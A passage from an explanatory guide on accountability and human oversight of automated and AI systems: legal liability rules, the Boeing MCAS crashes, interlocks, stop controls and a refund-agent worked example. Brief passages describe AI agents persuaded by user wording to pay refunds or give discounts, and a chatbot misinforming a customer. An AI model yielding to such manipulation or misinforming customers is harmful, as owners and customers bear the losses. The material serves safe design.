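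Strict liability can compensate the victim in the remaining cases, but it won't satisfy people who want to see someone punished. The philosopher John Danaher named this mismatch the "retribution gap" in 2016.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described nearly the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators although misleading instruments had contributed to their mistakes. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing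 situation.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how difficult it can be to settle who is responsible for what an automated system does. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

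That looks like a moral crumple zone, except that the operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named her inattention first in its finding of probable cause, then listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. She had a brake pedal, and an attentive driver might well have used it. But she had no realistic prospect of staying alert for hours when she rarely had to intervene, and experiments on monitoring give good reason to expect people to fail at that. I think she deserved some blame and the company deserved more than it received.

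Elish's evidence consists of case studies chosen because they show blame falling on the wrong person. They establish that this happens, but not how often. The delegation argument does not prevent it, because a company can agree that responsibility always lies with people, not machines, and still blame whichever operator was on shift.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a reply to both problems in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats used it without agreeing on a definition. Their version adapts a theory of free will, on which people control an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. They turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines:

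- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people it serves, and to the relevant facts of the situation. A car that slows because children may be near a school bus meets this condition at that moment.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the system's design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

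Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires someone to watch the machine continuously. An airbag can satisfy both, because it responds to the fact that people's lives are in danger and engineers understand how it works. A forgotten land mine fails the tracking condition because it reacts the same way to a soldier and a child. Having a person at the control panel isn't enough to satisfy both conditions, because an operator who approves every request without understanding any of them does not help meet the tracing condition. The account is therefore useful against moral crumple zones, where operators are blamed for failures they had little control over.

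When people's reasons conflict, the tracking condition does not settle whose should count. For example, a taxi passenger wants to arrive and a cyclist wants the car to wait. There is also no agreed way to score either tracking or tracing. Tracing is harder to satisfy when knowledge is scattered. The firm that trained an AI model may understand its faults, the firm that built an agent on it may understand the tools, and the owner may understand the customers, but no single person understands all three. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many hands" problem and argue that AI agents widen the information gaps between these companies.

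Meaningful human control is a design requirement, and a responsibility gap can still arise in any system that does not meet it. The practical advice is to identify a person who satisfies the tracing condition before switching the system on. If there is no such person, the owner knows that the system does not meet the requirement.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

California has turned the first step of the delegation argument into a rule for civil courts. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. When someone sues over harm they say an AI caused, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced the law in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), citing cases in which AI had coaxed children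 into self-harm or suicide.

The rule makes nobody liable by itself. A claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other legal ground, and defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. Matthias argued that no person could have foreseen what the machine would do, and a developer in California can still make that argument, as long as it says "we could not have known" instead of "the AI acted alone". Courts will have to work out how different those two arguments are. A defendant may also point to the fault of any other person or company, so a developer can still blame the operator.

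The best-known case on the same point is Canadian. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within the week. Air Canada refused the reduction, although one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

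In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The wording about a separate legal entity is the tribunal's, though people now often repeat it as Air Canada's own claim. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

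The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak basis for broader conclusions on its own, because it settled a small claim and does not bind other courts. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" and found its analysis rather superficial. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with tools that followed fixed programs.

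The decision also rested on negligence. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but the airline had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that presented test results and a record of corrections might win. The tribunal did not say how much checking counts as reasonable. Its decision does not mention the chatbot's developer or anyone supervising the conversation, so only the chatbot's owner was held responsible.

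### Legal duties of human oversight in the EU

Liability rules apply after harm occurs, but the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight beforehand for systems it classes as high-risk. Its terms differ from those used here. The "provider" is roughly the developer and the "deployer" roughly the owner, while "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors. The Act refers to the person at the control panel only as one of the "natural persons" to whom the deployer assigns oversight.

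Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July. Article 14 is mainly a duty on the developer, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it
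- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produced
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the owner to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the support they need. The owner must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend its use if the owner has reason to think that the system endangers people even when used as instructed. Requiring authority is valuable because an overseer who needs a manager's permission to stop the system does not have it. On paper at least, this is a rule against moral crumple zones. The duty to help overseers remain aware of over-reliance is weaker, because knowing about a bias may not prevent it and people who have been warned still miss errors.

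Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun for many systems. The new dates are:

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
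|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, for example in education, hiring or the courts | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

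Under the third row, a private employer that buys a hiring system in November 2027 may be able to use it for years without either article applying, as long as the design stays much the same.

Industrial machinery is now regulated separately. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, and these must reflect Article 14, so the developer of a factory robot will have to make oversight possible. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which contains the matching duty to appoint competent overseers. That leaves the factory owner's duties to general workplace safety law.

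An AI agent may fall outside both articles. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, since that depends largely on the intended use. The articles will probably cover an agent that decides who may have a loan, but usually not one that answers questions about parcels. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to software that people buy in order to supervise less.

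An owner can also legally become the developer. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original developer must then usually cooperate, including by telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty. The duty to cooperate is meant to deal directly with scattered knowledge, but the original developer can avoid it by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

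### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), applies to a much wider range of systems. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts can consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

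This removes much of the financial responsibility gap. A developer cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, so a developer also cannot always escape liability by arguing that the fault appeared later.

A version of Matthias's argument survives in the development risk defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This is much harder than showing that the company itself did not know. Member states may depart from the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it, so the same unforeseeable fault could lead to compensation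 in Finland but not in Germany.

Under the directive, courts will presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*. Failing to provide a working stop function could presumably trigger this once Article 14 of the AI Act applies. But the directive covers products from December 2026, and Article 14 starts a year later at the earliest, so people injured in the meantime won't be able to rely on Article 14 for this presumption.

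The directive's original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and several law firms still repeat that date. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May to "after 8 December 2026", so a product launched on the 9th is covered. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law, but many were running late. By Reed Smith's count in late summer, three of the 27 had finished and twelve had drafts. On 4 December Matheson was still waiting for Ireland to publish a draft, although the Irish government had said it would meet the deadline. These delays affect claims because a directive does not by itself create duties that one private party can enforce against another.

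It also has two large limits. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data, but not money lost because of bad advice, so Jake Moffatt could not have used it. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers and sellers, so national law governs claims against an owner who merely uses an AI system negligently. The EU had planned a separate directive to make such claims easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

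Britain may adopt part of this approach. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 about treating software and AI systems as products under strict liability. The consultation closes in January 2027, and any change in the law would come later.

### The person in the driving seat

Britain has already gone further on self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the crumple zone by changing who is answerable for the driving. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company that obtained the authorisation, called the authorised self-driving entity, must ensure that the car continues to meet the legal standard, and regulators can fine it or suspend the authorisation.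 If there is no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, the duties of oversight fall on a licensed company, called the "operator", rather than on the person watching a screen.

Under the Act, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore can't advertise a car as self-driving and then rely on the customer's vigilance to keep it safe.

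The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car issues a proper request and allows enough time. Someone who ignores the request can be prosecuted for what follows. The Act would probably not have protected the Uber operator in Tempe, because she was there to monitor a test car, which made her a driver in the ordinary sense.

Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 Act. When an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait while companies argue about software. The 2024 Act is well designed but still mostly a plan. Much of it depends on detailed regulations, and the government's timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027.

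### A responsibility table for a customer-service agent

Most organisations have no such Act for their own systems, so they must settle these matters themselves. In this invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers, change delivery addresses and pay refunds of up to €100 without human approval. A software company built the agent and updates it. One support supervisor watches it during the day.

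| | Developer (software company) | Owner (the shop) | Operator (the supervisor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | How the agent looks up policies, which tools it has, when a new version goes live | Return policy, the €100 limit, opening hours, staffing | Which conversations to open and when to take over |
| Can see | Test results and error reports, but no conversations | Complaints, weekly totals, and any record it asks for | A live list of conversations, and refunds once paid |
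| Can stop | The agent for every customer of every shop | The agent in this shop, or only its power to pay refunds | One conversation at a time |
| Duties | Correct faults, warn the shop about known limits | Give customers accurate information, compensate them if it is wrong | Prevent improper refunds |
| **Duty without the means** | **Must correct faults that appear only in conversations it cannot see** | **Must ensure accurate answers, but gets no notice of new versions** | **Must prevent refunds that become visible only after payment** |

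The supervisor's column makes the supervisor a crumple zone. If the agent pays out €4,000 overnight to people who have found wording that persuades it, the supervisor is to blame under the job description, despite being at home and having no way to stop the payments even at their desk. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar case in which Anthropic's Claude model, running an office vending machine, offered steep discounts because employees asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

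A flagged duty can be repaired by giving the person who holds it the means to carry it out, or by moving it to someone else. The shop could hold refunds above €30 until the supervisor approves them, or it could accept responsibility for losses under its own €100 limit. The second option is cheaper and probably fairer for small sums. For the other two flags, the contract can require the developer to give a week's notice of each new version, and require the shop to send the developer failed conversations with the customers' names removed.

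Suppose the agent tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a coat, when the policy allows 30. The shop should expect to pay her, as Air Canada did. In California, neither the shop nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously. The EU's product liability rules would not help her, because she has lost only money. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act would probably never apply to an agent like this one, but the Act's transparency duties do, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they began on 2 August 2026. The developer must design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Whether the shop can recover the cost of the coat from the developer depends on their contract, and many software contracts cap or exclude such claims.

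The table also needs a version for each shift, because the last column is empty once the supervisor goes home at eight, while the agent keeps working. The shop can name someone on call, switch off refunds until morning, or accept responsibility for whatever happens overnight. It should choose before the first night and write down who made the choice.

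## Setting the machine's limits and the ways people can step in

The online shop in the last example let its agent pay refunds of up to €100 without approval, but no reason was given for that figure. When setting a limit like this, it helps to ask how fast harm arrives, whether anyone can undo it, how well people understand the task and how much conditions vary. The answers differ between functions, so the shop has to ask these questions separately for refunds, address changes and complaints.

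### Which decisions to hand over

A machine's speed can be a reason to let it act alone or to slow it down, depending on where the danger comes from. Anti-lock brakes, which Shneiderman groups with airbags and pacemakers, respond to a skid that would get worse if they waited for the driver's approval. A shop's refund agent is also fast, but delaying a refund by ten minutes does no harm. Any sudden harm comes from the agent's own mistakes, so the shop can reduce it by slowing the agent down.

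Undoing an action often depends on good records and on noticing the problem quickly. High-frequency trading algorithms have caused crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, but Shneiderman notes that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate trading logs. A wrong delivery address is easy to correct until the van leaves, after which someone has to track down the parcel.

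For this purpose, people understand a task well if they can say in advance what a good result looks like and check whether the machine produced it. This can matter more than how capable the machine is. Zhu and Cai argue that a narrow coding agent, whose work goes through tests and appears as a list of changed lines, may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks around in a user's account. They add that demonstrations can mislead, because an agent that sometimes completes a customer-service task can be much less likely to succeed on every repeated attempt.

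A machine that performed well where its developer tried it can fail under other conditions. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the vending-machine agent that lost money at the Wall Street Journal did much better in Anthropic's own offices, with the same improved models and a second AI agent as its "CEO". This is a single case, but it suggests that a trial with friendly colleagues reveals little about how a machine will deal with strangers who want free things.

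For the shop's agent, the four questions might lead to the limits below. The assessments are invented.

| Function | How fast harm arrives | Undoing it | Understanding of the task | Conditions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say where a parcel is | Slowly | Send a correction | Good | Steady | Acts alone |
| Change a delivery address | Within hours | Easy until dispatch | Good | Thieves ask too | Acts alone until dispatch and notifies the customer |
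| Pay a refund | Within seconds | Difficult after payment | Good for the policy, poor for customers' stories | Change with each new trick | Acts alone up to a spending cap |
| Answer a claim that a product injured someone | Over days or weeks | The customer keeps the email | Poor | Different every time | Drafts a reply for a person to send |

The four answers don't add up to a score. For example, a badly handled injury claim does harm slowly, which gives a person plenty of time to write the reply, even though slow harm might seem to favour the agent. The hardest cases are poorly understood tasks in which outside danger arrives faster than people can react. Neither a person nor a machine is a safe choice then, so the owner may do better to avoid the situation, for example by driving more slowly.

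Zhu and Cai propose a stricter rule for widening an agent's powers over time. It requires evidence of where the agent's information came from, and evidence that its authority is limited, that somebody will detect failures, that recovery is safe, and that human control suits the risk. They present this as a rule of thumb, not an experimental finding. The rule is useful mainly because it requires more than success at the task. An agent can complete a thousand refunds correctly without anyone learning whether they could stop it.

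### Four designs for a pain pump

A patient-controlled pain pump lets people recovering from surgery, or suffering from severe cancer, give themselves pain medication such as morphine. Too much can stop a patient's breathing, and too little leaves them in pain that only they can feel. Shneiderman sketches four designs, one for each quadrant of his framework:

- Low automation with low human control: a drip bag that regularly delivers a fixed amount.
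- High automation with low human control: a machine that chooses the doses, using the time of day, the patient's activity and data from body sensors.
- Low automation with high human control: a pump that gives a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger, with an interlock to prevent overdoses.
- High automation with high human control: a pump with the same trigger, but with sensors and machine learning to fit each dose to the patient and the disease. The patient can find out why the pump limits the medication, and staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures and review the audit trails.

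The drip cannot respond to pain at all. The automatic machine has more information, but as Shneiderman notes, its sensors do not measure the pain the patient feels. More automation would not fix this, because the patient has the missing information. The trigger gives the patient an easy way to provide it.

The interlock on the trigger-operated pump has two parts. A lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, prevents a second dose too soon after the first, and a total limit restricts the amount given over one to four hours. An example with invented numbers, which are not medical guidance, shows why a pump needs both. Suppose each dose is 1 mg, the lockout is 6 minutes and the limit is 20 mg in any four hours. The lockout alone would allow ten doses an hour, or 40 mg in four hours, so the total limit halves the maximum. A patient who squeezes the trigger at every opportunity receives the twentieth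 dose after 114 minutes and must then wait just over two hours for another.

Those two hours could be very painful. The interlock prevents an overdose, but it cannot detect whether a patient is squeezing out of habit or because the prescription is too weak. A nurse can work that out if someone reports that the patient has reached the limit. This is a good argument for the control centre in the fourth design.

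The trigger also protects the patient, because someone too drowsy to squeeze it gets no more medication, although a well-meaning relative can defeat this protection by squeezing it for them. The fully automatic pump lacks this protection. The fourth design keeps the trigger but lets software choose the size of each dose, so a fault could make every dose too large. The lockout and total limit should therefore work independently of the software that learns. Shneiderman reports no trial of this design.

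### Interlocks and the conditions they check

Interlocks guard against human error in many other settings. Shneiderman's examples include self-cleaning ovens whose doors will not open above 600°F (about 315°C), cars that will not start until the driver passes a breath test, and train controls that prevent drivers from taking curves too fast. Software can do the same by checking that a value is within an allowed range. For example, a payment system that refuses any refund larger than the original price protects the shop from mistakes by both employees and AI agents.

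Unlike a warning, an interlock works even when nobody is paying attention. But it checks a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about, and the two can differ. The interlock on reverse thrust should allow it whenever the plane is on the ground, but the sensor detects the load on the landing gear. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed in Warsaw in rain and a tailwind, and one set of main wheels touched the runway well before the other. For about nine seconds the aircraft's logic did not register a landing and blocked the reversers and the spoilers, the wing panels that help a plane brake. The crew had no override. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

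A designer should ask what happens when an interlock wrongly blocks an action. In an oven, this might delay a meal, but on a landing aircraft it can be fatal, which is a reason to fit a better sensor or an override. However, an override also lets people make the mistake the interlock was meant to prevent, so it usually makes sense to restrict who can use it, as with the firefighters' controls in lifts.

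For an AI agent, the interlock belongs in the software around the model. Zhu and Cai call this software the harness and include in it spending limits, approval gates and password handling. A written instruction such as "never refund more than $50" is much weaker, because a customer may find wording that gets the agent to ignore it. Such wording has no effect on a limit enforced by a payment system that never reads the conversation.

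### The software that pilots were not told about

MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows the danger of relying on people as a safeguard without telling them what to guard against. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when it was already at a steep angle to the airflow. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. On two flights, a sensor wrongly reported a steep angle soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

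The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that MCAS first pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches, because the false reading was still there. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes.

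Indonesian investigators confirmed that the manual and the training left out MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. The US House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had explained MCAS to Southwest Airlines in a 2014 training presentation. On 30 March 2016, Boeing approved a redesign that let the software act at lower speeds. A few hours later, its chief technical pilot asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company delete MCAS from the manual. He described it as "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and the FAA eventually agreed to the deletion. The committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign.

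According to the investigations, Boeing had analysed what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, and had decided that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time. It therefore rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". This suggests that Shneiderman is wrong to attribute the omission to designers who believed that MCAS could not fail. In effect, the safety case relied on pilots to correct the problem, but the manual left them less prepared to do so.

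Boeing also had evidence that some pilots would be too slow. In November 2012 an engineer reported on simulator sessions in which one pilot responded in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would react too slowly. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and it later told the House Transportation Committee that it had found no record of giving any of them to the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer said that when he approved MCAS, he did not know about this result, the system's reliance on a single sensor or its repeated activation.

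Even the four-second reaction came from a test that was easier than the real emergency. According to the NTSB, Boeing moved the stabiliser in the simulator but did not simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to sort out several possible problems. Another alert would have shown them that the two sensors disagreed, but according to the House Transportation Committee, it was inoperable on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known this since 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

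The House Transportation Committee and the NTSB both found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react better than it had reason to expect. The committee's report was severe and written by its majority staff, and the NTSB worked from preliminary accident findings, but the committee's strongest evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) set the conditions for the aircraft's return to service, including a new version of MCAS with much tighter limits. The new MCAS needs input from both sensors and can act only once each time they detect a steep angle. It also cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot control the plane's pitch with the control column alone. Because of this last limit, a pilot who takes ten seconds to work out what is wrong, or never does, should still be able to fly the plane. The FAA also required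 special pilot training, including simulator sessions.

### Pausing, stopping, undoing and taking over

Limits never cover everything, so people also need ways to intervene. Each of the usual ones has its own way of failing:

- Pause: the machine waits and can continue later. This fails if the world moves on in the meantime, for example if an agent resumes a purchase at yesterday's price. An aircraft cannot pause at all.
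- Stop: the machine ends its work. This fails if the work has already moved elsewhere, such as to a bank's payment queue or to a second agent that carries on with its part of the job.
- Undo: someone restores the earlier state. This requires a record of that state, and fails once other people have acted on the result. A shop can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it cannot make a customer forget an email.
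- Change the goal: the machine continues with different instructions. This suits a machine that is doing the wrong thing competently. It fails when the new goal is as vague as the old one, and work left over from the old plan may get in the way.
- Narrow the permissions: the machine keeps running but loses a power, such as paying refunds. This causes the least disruption, but fails if there is another route to the same harm. An agent that can no longer pay refunds may start handing out discount codes.
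- Take over by hand: a person does the work. This fails if the person is out of practice, does not know what state the machine has left things in, or cannot keep up with the volume.

An operator often needs more than one way to step in. If a refund agent goes wrong, the operator might first remove its power to pay, then cancel the queued payments, and then answer the waiting customers by hand. A single stop button would do only part of this, and would also cut off customers asking about parcels. The control panel should make clear what each command affects. "Stop" could mean that the agent starts no new refunds or that no more money leaves the account, and an operator in a hurry may assume the wrong one.

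### When stopping is dangerous

Switching a machine off leaves everything in the state it had reached, which may be a bad one. This mattered on the three flights with the faulty sensor readings. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The pilots then trimmed the plane by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

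The Ethiopian crew apparently used the same switches, but by then the stabiliser was already holding the nose down. The cutout worked as designed and stopped MCAS from making this worse, but it didn't correct the problem. It also disconnected the pilots' own electric switches, the easiest way to correct it, because both sets of commands went through the same motor. The crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric commands to raise the nose, which suggests that somebody had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

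A machine needs a safe fallback state that it can enter when something goes wrong and remain in without causing harm. If an aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely without a system, the FAA requires that system to remain available after any single failure. If the aircraft can manage without it, the system may switch itself off. The FAA allows the new MCAS to switch itself off because it acts only at angles that the plane should never reach in normal flight, and because a pilot can still lower the nose without it. If the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS now shuts down for the rest of the flight and a light alerts the crew.

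Some commenters on the FAA's plan, including families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, questioned whether two sensors were enough. With two sensors, the system can detect that one is wrong, but not which one. A third would let it go with the majority and keep working. The FAA replied that a third sensor was unnecessary because the plane is safe without MCAS. That argument is sound as long as the shutdown works and the pilots understand the light.

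Many machines have no single fallback that is always safe. A driverless car can usually stop safely at the kerb, but not on a railway crossing. Shutting down a pain pump prevents an overdose but leaves the patient in pain, so a nurse has to know within minutes. Software can also stop partway through a task. If an agent cancels an order and then loses power before paying the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Designers can group such steps so that either all of them happen or none do, or have the agent record a checkpoint after each step so that a person can finish the job.

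### The time test

Even a good stop control is useless if the person reaches it too late. Whether someone can intervene in time depends on four delays:

detection + pick-up + understanding + effect < time to irreversible harm

Human intervention involves four delays. Detection is the time from the machine's first wrong action to the first sign that a person could notice. Pick-up is the time until somebody starts to look into it, and understanding is the time until that person has chosen the right response. Effect is the time the command takes to stop the harm. A common error is to start counting from the alert instead of the mistake. If the four delays add up to more than the time available, human intervention is not a safeguard against that harm, even if the person at the control panel is assigned to intervene.

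In the manoeuvre that Boeing simulated, a four-second reaction passed this test, but a reaction of more than ten seconds failed it. A designer who used the typical pilot's reaction time would therefore have approved the system, but for a deadly hazard the designer should use the slow pilot's. FAA guidance assumed a reaction time of three seconds, but an international review panel cited by the House Transportation Committee could not tell what this figure was based on and thought it might be too short. An owner should measure these delays with people who have other work to do and do not know that a fault is coming.

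In an invented example, an online shop's agent starts paying refunds to anyone who uses a certain phrase. It issues 20 refunds a minute at $50 each, or $1,000 a minute. An alert appears after 30 seconds, but the supervisor is on the phone with a customer and doesn't open it for another 240 seconds. The supervisor then takes 120 seconds to see that the refunds are improper and presses stop, which takes effect 10 seconds later. By then 400 seconds have passed, and the agent has paid about 133 refunds, or roughly $6,700.

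If the shop is willing to lose $1,000, it has 60 seconds, so it fails the test by a wide margin. Breaking down the loss shows where an improvement would help:

| Delay | Seconds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | $500 |
| Pick-up | 240 | $4,000 |
| Understanding | 120 | $2,000 |
| Effect | 10 | About $170 |

A perfect stop button would save about $170. A second supervisor who opened the alert within 30 seconds would save $3,500, but the total delay would still be 190 seconds, more than three times the limit. The shop cannot realistically pass by making people faster, so it has to slow the harm or reduce its size.

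### A holding period, a spending cap or prior approval

The shop could hold each refund for 15 minutes before any money leaves its account. It could put a $1,000 cap on the agent's total refunds in any 24 hours, or require the supervisor to approve every refund. With the same invented figures, the three remedies compare as follows:

| | Holding period | Spending cap | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
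| Loss if the supervisor responds in 400 seconds | None, with 500 seconds to spare | $1,000 at most | None, if the supervisor rejects the bad requests |
| Loss if nobody looks for ten hours | About $585,000 | $1,000 at most | None |
| Cost to honest customers | A short delay | No refunds once the agent reaches the cap | A wait for the supervisor, perhaps until morning |
| Depends on | Someone noticing, and a way to cancel the whole queue | A reliable count in the payment system | The supervisor's judgement on every request |

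The holding period passes the time test because it makes an otherwise irreversible payment reversible for 15 minutes. Customers would hardly notice, since refunds to a bank card often take days. But the delay only helps if someone uses it to step in. If the fault starts just after the supervisor goes home, the agent makes the same payments 15 minutes later. The stop command must also cover refunds that are already waiting, or those payments will still go out after the agent has stopped.

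The cap works whether or not anyone is watching, so it is the better protection overnight. It limits proper refunds as well as bad ones, so if the shop recalls a faulty kettle, the agent may reach the cap by lunchtime through proper payments alone. Someone then has to check what used up the money before raising the cap. A thief can also stay under the cap by taking a few hundred dollars a day, so the shop still needs to review its records.

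Prior approval is in theory the strongest of the three, but at 20 requests a minute the supervisor would have three seconds for each, and people who face a constant stream of requests tend to approve them without reading them. It works much better for a few large or unusual refunds, where a careful look is worth the delay.

The shop can combine the three, using the cap at all hours, the holding period while someone is on duty, and approval only for large sums. The original limit of €100 per refund would have done little here, because every bad refund was well below it and nothing limited how many the agent could pay.

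## Deciding what the control panel should show

In the refund example, the shop lost about $2,000 in the 120 seconds the supervisor took to see that the agent's payments were improper. A better control panel could have reduced that loss. It is safer to design a panel by starting from what the operator needs to know and then looking for a source that can supply it, because some of the most important information comes from outside the machine. Designers tend instead to start from the data a machine already produces and fit as much of it as they can on the screen.

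### The operator's questions

Seven questions cover most of what an operator needs to know. In a 1995 theory, the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Six of the seven questions fit one of these levels. The answers below are invented, for an agent handling a refund.

| Question | Level | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Perception | Checking whether the coat has come back |
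| What has failed? | Perception | The parcel carrier's system has not replied for four minutes |
| Why is it doing that? | Comprehension | The customer reports that the coat arrived torn |
| Is it within its limits? | Comprehension | $80, against a limit of $100 per refund |
| How well is it performing? | Comprehension | Three of its last 40 refunds were for the wrong amount |
| What will it do next? | Projection | Pay the $80 in 12 minutes |
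| What can I do about it? | None | Cancel the payment, change the amount or take over the conversation |

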